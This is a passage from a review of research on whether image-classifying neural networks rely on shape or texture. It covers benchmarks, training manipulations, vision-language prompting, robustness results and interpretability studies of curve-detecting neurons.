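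The size of the pieces cannot explain why scrambling did so little harm. An average cell has the area of a square about 40 pixels wide, and the standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy with squares only slightly smaller, at 37 pixels. The two tests differed in their networks, photographs and scoring rules, but also in the shape of the pieces, which matters a great deal. Heinert and colleagues tried several ways of scrambling the images on 43 models. Average accuracy was 85 percent with irregular cells and 69 percent with an 8-by-8 grid of squares, but it fell to half that, 34 percent, when squares of about the same size were turned 45 degrees to form diamonds.

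Heinert and colleagues chose irregular cells after this comparison, using agreement with the conflict test as one criterion. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.91 with irregular cells and 0.27 with the square grid, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. The close agreement therefore partly results from how they chose the method, and should not count as independent confirmation of the texture bias. Because a different filter or grid can reverse the ranking of shape and texture, these experiments do not settle it.

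### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues avoided comparing damage by building separate pictures for each cue. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each category has 300 source images. For the shape pictures, they separated the object from its background, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. In a study, 66 people identified 99 percent of the shape pictures and 87 percent of the texture pictures, so both cues were much easier to recognize than in the conflict images.

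Networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the score depends on how high they rank the right one. This measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for picture i. If a network ranks the correct label first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third, its score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/100) / 3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts only the first picture. Kim and colleagues report separate scores for shape and texture, so a network can do well or badly on both.

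A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 0.05 on shape and 0.72 on texture, as one would expect of a network that cannot relate distant parts of an image. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored almost the same on both cues. Its results differ sharply from those of the conflict test, particularly when the training changes:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape score | Texture score |
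|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cropping only | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A modern recipe that includes CutMix | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Heavy adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, makes ResNet-50 look strongly shape-biased in the conflict test. But the adversarially trained network was worse than the basic one at recognizing shape on its own. The modern recipe greatly improved shape recognition but produced no improvement on the conflict test. The two tests also rank network designs differently. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 on conflict images (0.26 compared with 0.11) but a lower shape score (0.36 compared with 0.55).

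Geirhos and colleagues gave up on edge drawings because white contours on a black background are unlike anything in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing categories that networks can recognize in this form, and the CNNs' top answer was the correct shape in 46 percent of the pictures. But the shape and texture scores come from different categories, so equal scores may only mean that a network found the shape categories, such as clocks, about as easy to recognize as the texture categories, such as strawberries. With less distinctive categories, shape-focused training no longer had the expected effects on the balance between the two scores.

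Kim and colleagues defend the benchmark by pointing out that training methods meant to strengthen shape recognition raise the shape share of its scores, whereas Burgert and colleagues' measure does not show this consistently. That argument assumes that the methods work as intended, which is part of what the tests are used to find out. The benchmark's main contribution is to measure how well a network can recognize a cue when no stronger cue overshadows it, but a network may have this ability without using it on photographs in which other cues are available.

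### Two names for the same local structure

Even perfect transformations would not end the dispute, because the researchers define shape and texture differently. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts, such as the neck of a bottle, as local shape, and reserve "texture" for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. Geirhos and colleagues treat the same necks as part of a texture when bottles fill the picture.

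A network might detect bottle necks and add up how many it finds, wherever they are. Given a conflict image with the outline of a boat and a texture of bottles, it would answer "bottle", which the conflict test counts as a texture answer. If the 6-by-6 shuffle cuts through the neck in a photograph of one bottle, the network would fail, which the suppression test counts as reliance on local shape. Both results come from the same mechanism, a detector for a small piece of structure that ignores the arrangement of the whole. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original experiment may have picked up reliance on local shape. REFINED-BIAS separates shape from texture differently from both tests, defining texture as structure that repeats and shape as structure that doesn't, even when it is local.

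The texture hypothesis compares texture with *global* shape, and the figures from Burgert and colleagues slightly favor it on that comparison. The standard ResNet-50 lost 17 percent of its accuracy when they suppressed global shape and 20 percent when they suppressed texture, although their filter left about half of the texture in place. The results of both tests are compatible with a network that relies on local structure, whatever one calls it, and makes little use of the overall arrangement.

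The coarse shuffle is weak evidence for that last point. People lost only 3.5 percent of their accuracy under it, even though they can perceive how an object's parts are arranged. A square 75 pixels wide can show enough of a dog to identify it. The small loss shows that these photographs can be classified without the arrangement, but leaves open whether a network could use the arrangement when other cues are not enough.

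### When only the arrangement differs

Doshi and colleagues built a test for that case from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made by putting the same 16 square pieces in two different orders, so that one picture shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. An image generator produced the pieces by refining both arrangements together until each looked like its animal. A network that ignores the order of the pieces can't tell the two pictures apart.

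The test has 72 pairs and nine animal categories, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would solve about 1.2 percent of the pairs (1/9 × 1/9). ResNet-50 solved 17 percent. A vision transformer trained on labeled images solved 24 percent, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, solved 78 percent. This difference was not visible in the two transformers' ImageNet accuracy, which was nearly the same at 76 and 75 percent. The best models approached human performance.

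A model might solve the anagrams using the lines where pieces meet, since these change with the order of the pieces. BagNets should be good at this because they specialize in small patches, but they solved only 1 to 6 percent of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues also compared how the models represent the pictures. Even in its last layer, ResNet-50 represented two pictures of different animals made from the same pieces more similarly than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained on images and text, did the opposite in its later layers.

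Doshi and colleagues also restricted which image patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that solved 61 percent of the pairs. The score fell sharply when each patch could exchange information only with its close neighbors, but hardly changed when it could do so only with more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore uses relations between distant patches to recognize these animals. Across all 86 models, the anagram score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in the other.

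The pictures imitate black paintings on a gray background, and ResNet-50 learned from photographs, so some of its failures may come from the unfamiliar style. SigLIP's varied training data may have helped it with that style. But style is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ResNet-50's representations followed the pieces so closely.

A high anagram score also doesn't mean that a model depends on arrangement in everyday use. Models trained on images and text are among the best at anagrams. Burgert and colleagues tested one such model, CLIP, and it kept 96 percent of its accuracy when they shuffled the nine large squares, compared with 83 percent for the standard ResNet-50. If CLIP is also good at anagrams, it can recognize an object by the arrangement of its parts but, much like the human participants, seldom needs to.

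## What changes a model's shape bias, and what the bias predicts

A useful measure of which cue a model relies on should change when training makes that cue more or less informative, and it should predict how the model handles other kinds of images. Shape bias responds strongly to training, but it has been a much weaker predictor.

### Training on images with uninformative textures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself causes the texture bias. If small patches are enough to classify most of its photographs, a network can do well in training without learning how larger structures fit together. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which a style-transfer program repainted every photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a large collection. The outline of the object mostly survives, but its surface no longer indicates the category.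 They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the conflict images, so a network could not do well on the conflict test merely by adapting to one method.

BagNets served as a control because they can use only information from small patches of an image. The table shows how often each network's top five predictions included the correct category.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
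|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are therefore far less useful once the textures are random, but the BagNet with the largest patches still succeeded on almost half the images, probably by using pieces of contour. Stylized-ImageNet rewards a network for using larger structures, but not necessarily the whole shape.

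Training on these stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. What the network learned also carried over to ordinary photographs, where its top-five accuracy was 82.6 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 percent on stylized ones. However, the network trained on stylized images was less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs, where its first guess was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent.

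### Milder changes to the training images

Hermann and colleagues showed that much less drastic changes can also raise shape bias. A standard training step cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and enlarges it. The rectangle can cover as little as 8 percent of the picture, so a photograph of a dog may become a picture of fur. When they used a fixed crop from the center instead, shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent in ResNet-50 and also increased in the three other networks they tested. ImageNet accuracy fell in all four networks.

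They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
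| + distorted colors | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent distortions | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

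Shape answers more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise only because the network got worse at texture. Color distortion and blur together added 11 points of shape bias without lowering ImageNet accuracy, but most of the later gains did lower it.

The training objective mattered less than these distortions. SimCLR trains a network, without labels, to represent distorted copies of the same picture similarly. It produced a shape bias of 37.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on pictures distorted in the same way produced 40.4 percent, so the distortions probably account for SimCLR's advantage.

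The effects of architecture were also fairly small. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered its shape bias from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual pathway of primates, had a shape bias of 20.3 percent. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the training data matter most, which fits their finding that CNNs can learn to classify by shape about as easily as by texture when trained on labels for shape.

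### Changing the cue with words

The networks discussed so far always perform the same task, but a vision-language model, which connects an image encoder to a language model, can receive different instructions about the same picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the conflict images to more than twenty such models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers listed the 16 categories and asked which one best described the image. Most of the models that followed this format had a shape bias between 53 and 74 percent, well above ResNet-50's 22 percent and well below the human 96 percent.

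Many of these models use a CLIP transformer as their image encoder, which by itself has a shape bias of about 60 percent. But learning from captions does not guarantee a bias that high. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 scored only 20.8 percent, slightly below the same design trained on ImageNet. So architecture can matter more than the comparisons by Hermann and colleagues suggest, although the CLIP transformer is also much larger than the ResNet-50 version. The training task also matters. After further training on ImageNet, a CLIP transformer's shape bias dropped from 59.8 to 32.1 percent, while the share of conflict images in which it named either the shape or the texture hardly changed. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a marked shift toward shape in image encoders trained with language guidance on a small version of ImageNet.

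Gavrikov and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing a model's prompt but not its weights. Neutral rewordings made almost no difference, with five versions of the question giving LLaVA-NeXT 7B a shape bias between 59.2 and 60.2 percent. Asking models to identify the "primary texture" had a larger effect than neutral rewording, and usually a larger one than asking for the "primary shape". The researchers then had another language model search for more effective prompts, giving it the shape bias and accuracy that each attempt produced. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 percent depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the result doesn't show how well these prompts would work on new images.

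Editing the images had a much stronger effect than changing the prompt. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, adding noise raised shape bias to 89.5 percent and shuffling small patches lowered it to 8.4 percent, although edits this strong can destroy one of the cues. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues asked participants for the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70 percent.

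A prompt that asks for the texture also makes the texture the correct answer, so part of the shift measures how well the model follows instructions. But no single instruction reveals the model's true preference. Even the task format can change the bias. LLaVA-NeXT 34B had a shape bias of 56 percent on multiple-choice questions and 66 percent when it wrote captions. For these models, shape bias depends on the task and the prompt, so a reported figure is incomplete without them.

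Gavrikov and colleagues also looked for the point at which a model settles on one cue. The models they examined gave nearly all the probability to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture for only 17.7 percent of the images. They inferred that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model then disregards one. The effect of prompts supports the claim that the encoder passes on both, since an instruction could not bring out a cue that the encoder had removed. It is less certain that the language model disregards one, because a model can retain information about a cue while giving the corresponding answer almost no probability.

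*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested how newer models handle conflicts between images and text. It gave them two slightly different cues to the same quantity and compared the weight each cue received with the weight its reliability warranted. The two weights matched closely in Qwen3-VL-32B, with a slope of 0.99, but the slope was only 0.23 in Phi-4-multimodal. In some models, the preferred cue therefore depends on how clear each cue is in the particular input.

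### Whether shape bias brings robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network with a stronger shape bias should classify distorted images more accurately, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. Their ResNet-50 trained on stylized images outperformed the standard one on every distortion they tried except blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption where a lower error score is better, the standard network scored 76.7 and a network trained on both ordinary and stylized images scored 69.3.

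But the network trained only on stylized images, which had a shape bias of 81 percent, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network. It did better on noise but much worse on two of the four kinds of blur. It was also much less accurate on undamaged photographs, so its score may overstate how much the corruptions reduced its accuracy. Object detection shows the same pattern. On one benchmark, the standard network scored 70.7 and the one trained only on stylized images scored 70.6, while a network trained on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs scored 75.1. The clearest gains came from training on both kinds of images rather than from the strongest shape bias.

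Stylized training makes texture uninformative, but it also shows the network much more varied images, and either change could make it more robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet categories. Some versions also learned from edge drawings, which remove texture without adding stylistic variety. All the networks were about 87 percent accurate on uncorrupted photographs. The table gives their shape and texture answers on 100 conflict images and their average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

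| Images added to the ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

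Training on edge drawings quadrupled the network's shape answers but made it slightly less robust. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles in the training images produces the robustness and that the stronger shape bias is a byproduct.

They ranked the networks mainly by their number of shape answers, but the usual ratio gives a different order. The network trained with edge drawings has a shape bias of 46 / (46 + 15), or 75 percent, and the one trained with stylized photographs has 34 / (34 + 2), or 94 percent. So by the ratio, stylized photographs produce both the stronger shape bias and the greater robustness. The main conclusion still holds, because the network trained with edge drawings has a far higher ratio than the standard network's 22 percent but is less robust, and the most robust network has a ratio of only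 63 percent.

A further experiment suggests that the standard network had already learned more about shape than its answers showed. Mummadi and colleagues kept its pattern detectors fixed and retrained only the settings that rescale and shift their outputs. Retraining on stylized photographs raised the number of shape answers on 400 conflict images from 63 to 130, and retraining on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43 to 77 percent. They concluded that ordinary training produces shape features and robust features but gives them little weight. This is plausible, although rescaling the detectors' outputs in many layers can also combine them in new ways.

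### Predictions across many networks

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Networks with a stronger shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hermann and colleagues had instead found that shape bias rose with accuracy among 16 networks of different designs. The two results are compatible, since a better design may extract more information of every kind, whereas training a given design to favor shape can make it lose useful texture information.

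Beyond ordinary photographs, what shape bias predicted depended on how a network was trained. Many of the 48 networks had undergone adversarial training, and these were best at recognizing sketches, cartoons and other unusual renderings, and at resisting deliberate attacks, when their shape bias was near 50 percent. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on unusual renderings and not significantly with the other kinds of generalization. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that none of the biases they measured, including shape bias, could explain generalization as a whole.

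The link with unusual renderings makes sense, because sketches lack the textures of photographs. Hermann and colleagues found the same link, but it weakened at higher levels of shape bias. As shape bias rose from 19.5 to 36.1 percent, accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4 to 29.8 percent. When further training changes raised shape bias to 62.2 percent, accuracy on sketches rose by less than one more percentage point.

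Some of these predictions may be weak because of how shape bias was measured. Gavrikov and Keuper used the conflict test, and Kim and colleagues point out that a higher score on it may only mean that a network has become less sensitive to texture. Doshi and colleagues report that models with high scores on visual anagrams also do better on other tests that depend on shape. A more direct measure of shape recognition may therefore predict performance better, at least on closely related tasks.

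Newer training methods still tend to change shape bias and robustness together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how sharpness, contrast and color vision develop from infancy, and reports the strongest reliance on shape so far, along with greater resistance to corruptions and adversarial attacks. As with stylized images, the robustness could come from training on degraded images rather than from relying on shape. Separating these explanations would require a comparison like the one Mummadi and colleagues made.

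### Texture in natural photographs

All of these studies measure texture bias on artificial images. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure how much texture influences a model's classification of unaltered photographs. They first ran about 363,000 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "waffled", through a ResNet-50 and recorded which objects it predicted, which gave them a typical pattern of predictions for each texture. They then compared the network's output for a photograph with these patterns and labeled the photograph with the texture whose pattern was most similar.

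For each object category, they called the most common texture label the dominant texture. Accuracy differed by as much as 66 percentage points between photographs with the dominant texture and photographs with other textures. They also examined ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify. In more than 90 percent of these photographs, the texture label did not match the dominant texture of the correct category. They concluded that texture bias explains these errors.

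The method is partly circular, because the texture label comes from the network's own output. Suppose the network mistakes a lizard for a honeycomb because of the background. Its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will give the photograph a honeycomb-like texture label, whatever caused the mistake. Misclassified photographs will therefore tend to get a "wrong" texture label, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

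Hoak and colleagues checked the labels with ten graduate students, who chose which of four textures best matched each photograph. The students agreed with the method 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The labels therefore reflect something visible, but the check used ordinary ImageNet photographs and not the misclassified ones, where the circularity matters most.

Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison also gives reason to doubt that texture bias is the main cause of the errors on ImageNet-A, because the only networks that did noticeably better on it were those with a strong texture bias. A more convincing test would be to have people label the textures in the misclassified photographs, then alter those textures and see whether the network's answers improve.

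## Neurons that respond to shape

Researchers can study one neuron at a time to find which patterns make it respond, instead of testing a whole network's answers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced an unusually detailed project of this kind at OpenAI, most of it on InceptionV1. The team chose curve detectors as an early test case because they fall somewhere between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts exist in CNNs, and single neurons that detect ears or faces, which many researchers doubt exist.

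### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization creates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. If a(x) is the activation for image x, the program searches for

x* = arg max a(x)

which means the image with the highest activation. Any pattern that appears in the result is there because it helped to excite the neuron. But the result is an extreme case, and it may say little about the neuron's response to an ordinary photograph.

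Researchers therefore also look at dataset examples, which are photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees. But many properties occur together in photographs, so it can be hard to tell which one the neuron detects. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) gave the example of a neuron in layer 4b that responds to photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect the whole head, only snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads, so the dispute about shape and texture arises even for a single neuron.

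Two further methods come from neuroscience. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as researchers vary one property, such as orientation. Synthetic stimuli are pictures that researchers draw themselves, which lets them change one property while keeping the rest constant.

### The curve detectors in layer 3b

InceptionV1's ten curve detectors are in layer 3b, the fifth layer by the team's count. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Feature visualization always produced curves for these neurons, even when the team set it to favor varied images.

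The team examined one of the ten, 3b:379, most closely. It is active in only about 11 percent of cases. The photographs that excited it most had curves in its preferred orientation, and those that excited it weakly had flatter or tilted ones. Curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation inhibited it most. Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, so the neuron could be mistaken for a clock detector. To find out which part of a picture it was responding to, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight of its connection to 3b:379. These contributions traced the curves in the picture.

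Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He labeled each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing orientation or an unrelated image. Strong activations corresponded closely to curves. However, strong activations are rare, and most of the images that excited the neuron slightly had no obvious curve. The team therefore weighted each activation level a by its probability p(a):

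average activation = Σ a × p(a)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 100 on 1 percent of inputs and 2 on another 50 percent. Each group adds 1 to the average, so the rare strong responses count as much as the frequent weak ones. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's average activation.

The team suspected that labeling errors and noise explain much of the remaining 45 percent, because the contributions from the previous layer showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is plausible, but it uses information from the network to overrule Cammarata's labels, which were supposed to be an independent check. Later neurons receive the whole signal, including the part the labels don't explain.

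The other two methods gave clearer results. When the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, its response gradually faded and the next detector's grew. When they drew curves of different orientations and radii, the strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average for photographs. A sharp corner produced a weaker response, mainly when one of its sides ran along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner. The figure of 24 standard deviations is good evidence that the neurons are selective for curves, but it doesn't measure how much they affect the network's answer.

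Brightness, color and texture made little difference to the neurons' responses, though the neurons respond somewhat more when the two sides of a curve have different colors. They also respond more to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team could not explain why, but its suggestions included the spokes of wheels, the marks on clock faces and a possible role in detecting fur. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the neurons' responses by several standard deviations.

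### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

These experiments connect images with a neuron's response. The network's weights show how earlier neurons produce that response. A neuron in a convolutional layer adds up the activations a of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight w, over a small window of positions:

total input = b + Σ w × a

Here b is a constant, and the neuron stays inactive if the total is negative. Activity at a position excites the neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

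Layer 3a, just before 3b, has simpler curve detectors. The weights from one of these to a 3b curve detector with the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, in which the positive weights lie along a curve. The 3b neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that this pattern rotates with the orientation of the neuron, although they illustrated it with four detectors chosen for their especially clean weights.

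Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of the curve-detection algorithm by rebuilding it without training. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in artificial curve detectors. These detectors responded to drawn curves similarly to the natural neurons over a range of radii and orientations.

This is a demanding test, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working neurons. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves in much the same way as InceptionV1, though InceptionV1 may also do other things. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that its curve detectors have many smaller incoming weights whose role they don't understand. Those weights might matter more in photographs, which have textures and cluttered backgrounds, than in clean drawings.

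The outgoing weights connect the curve detectors to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. One neuron in the next layer responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Later layers also contain circuits that depend on how parts fit together. A neuron in layer 4c responds to cars when wheels are at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows are at the top. Another circuit processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways. Some neurons in these pathways respond to a head and neck only if the head is on the correct side.

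This circuit surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. The circuit is better evidence for the shape hypothesis than the curve detectors are, since it concerns the arrangement of parts. Olah also reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. But the individual parts also have more direct connections to the later head detectors, which bypass the left and right pathways, so a jumble of parts might still activate a head detector to some extent.

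### Whether feature visualizations can mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raised the most serious objection to this kind of research by showing that a feature visualization can have nothing to do with what a neuron does on photographs. Geirhos also led the original cue-conflict study.

The researchers demonstrated this by adding a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose one neuron responds to feathers and another to donuts. The researchers trained a separate classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization, and it was right 99.5 percent of the time. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal, so a new neuron responds only to feathers. During feature visualization, it blocks the feather signal instead, so the new neuron's visualization shows a donut. The researchers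 could make a neuron's visualization show any image they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every visualization in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they gave all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without any loss of accuracy.

Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the OpenAI team studied, so these demonstrations show only what is possible. A further experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1. The researchers made a visualization for each category's output neuron, fed it back into the network and compared its activations in each layer with those of photographs. They put the similarity on a scale:

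score = (V − D) / (S − D)

V is the similarity between photographs of a category and its visualization, S is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and D is the similarity between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means the network processes the visualization much like another photograph of the category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. In those layers, a visualization of "cat" and a photograph of a pizza produced activations that were about equally different from those for a photograph of a cat.

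The paper's mathematical argument explains why even a perfect visualization has limits. Knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum says little about the values in between. Take two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a "visualization" of their extremes would be identical. At x = 0.8, however, f is 0.8, close to its maximum, while g is about 0.11, close to its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same problem affects neural networks in general. Without strong additional knowledge of a neuron, seeing its most and least exciting images does not guarantee that someone can correctly predict even whether a new image will bring the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum.

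The curve detector findings can be defended well against this criticism. The OpenAI team asked whether the image that most excites a neuron is representative, and tested the neurons with photographs, rotated photographs and drawn curves. These tests measured responses between the extremes, which is the missing information according to the mathematical argument. The weights and the rebuilt circuit provide another kind of evidence. The experiment on unaltered visualizations tested output neurons, which are far from the curve detectors, so it does not show that visualizations of the curve detectors are misleading.

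The reply is weaker for most other neurons, because the team spent months on the curve detectors but only a few minutes on many others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, yet Olah used it to confirm that the neuron in layer 4b responds to dogs' heads. The visualization showed eyes, a snout and fur arranged like a head, which Olah took as evidence that the neuron doesn't merely detect snouts or fur. Feature visualization looks for the image that excites a neuron most, so it can show that this neuron responds most strongly to the full arrangement, but not how strongly it would respond to fur alone. The neuron's weights and its responses to synthetic heads would be better evidence, and Olah and colleagues suggest both.

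### Features that no single neuron shows

Studying single neurons can also miss information about shape. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The network can spread one feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. For example, after the car detector in layer 4c, the network carries the car signal mainly through neurons that otherwise detect dogs.

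A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers. Each describes the activations x at one position in an image as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in the image. Training penalizes using many patterns at once, which favors patterns that each have one meaning. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many patterns as there were neurons in the part of the layer under study.

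The ten curve detectors leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton found patterns that respond to curves in several of these gaps, and tested them with the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a separate pattern for each orientation and a third that still combined them. A stronger penalty weakened the combined pattern and strengthened the two separate ones, which suggests that the combination was partly a flaw in the autoencoder.

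In another of Gorton's examples, which bears more directly on texture, a neuron in layer 3b responds to the boundaries of objects, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split this neuron's response into a general boundary detector and a detector for the boundaries of fur. If so, the neuron carries signals for both shape and texture. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic survey. They show more of what the layer represents, but not how much each pattern contributes to the network's answers.

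### Curve detectors in a texture-biased network

The GoogLeNet that gave 68.8 percent texture answers in the conflict test had the same architecture as the OpenAI team's InceptionV1, but not necessarily the same weights. At least two versions with different weights exist, and Geirhos and colleagues described theirs only as "pre-trained on standard ImageNet", which doesn't identify the version. Gorton found that small errors in a copy made for other software significantly changed the model's behavior. The 68.8 percent figure therefore may not apply exactly to the network in which the OpenAI team found its curve detectors.

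Different weights probably wouldn't remove the puzzle, though. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every substantial vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50. AlexNet and close relatives of the other two preferred texture in the conflict test. Olah and colleagues describe as anecdotal their evidence that the same features recur across networks, but for curve detectors it covers several of the network designs in the dispute.

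They also respond to the texture literature in a footnote that cites the conflict test and the work on BagNets. They say that many of the skeptical papers are nuanced, but that people often take them to mean that networks understand only texture. Against that reading, they cite thousands of hours spent studying neurons and their belief that most of those neurons are understandable. Their evidence refutes the claim that CNNs detect only texture, but not the texture hypothesis, which only ranks texture above global shape.

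A curve detector could even affect every score without affecting the choice between two categories. The ratio of the probabilities that a network gives to "cat" and "elephant" depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(cat) / P(elephant) = e^(score for cat − score for elephant)

Suppose that curves in an animal's outline add 2 to both the cat and elephant scores. The difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the ratio of the two probabilities. The curve detectors would help the network tell animals from keyboards, but the elephant skin could still determine whether the network chooses cat or elephant.

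Curve detectors may also contribute to answers based on texture. In conflict images whose texture is made up of many clocks, the clocks' rims may excite neurons such as 3b:379 and so favor the answer "clock". If the team's suggestion about fur is right, curve detectors might help the network recognize an animal by its coat.

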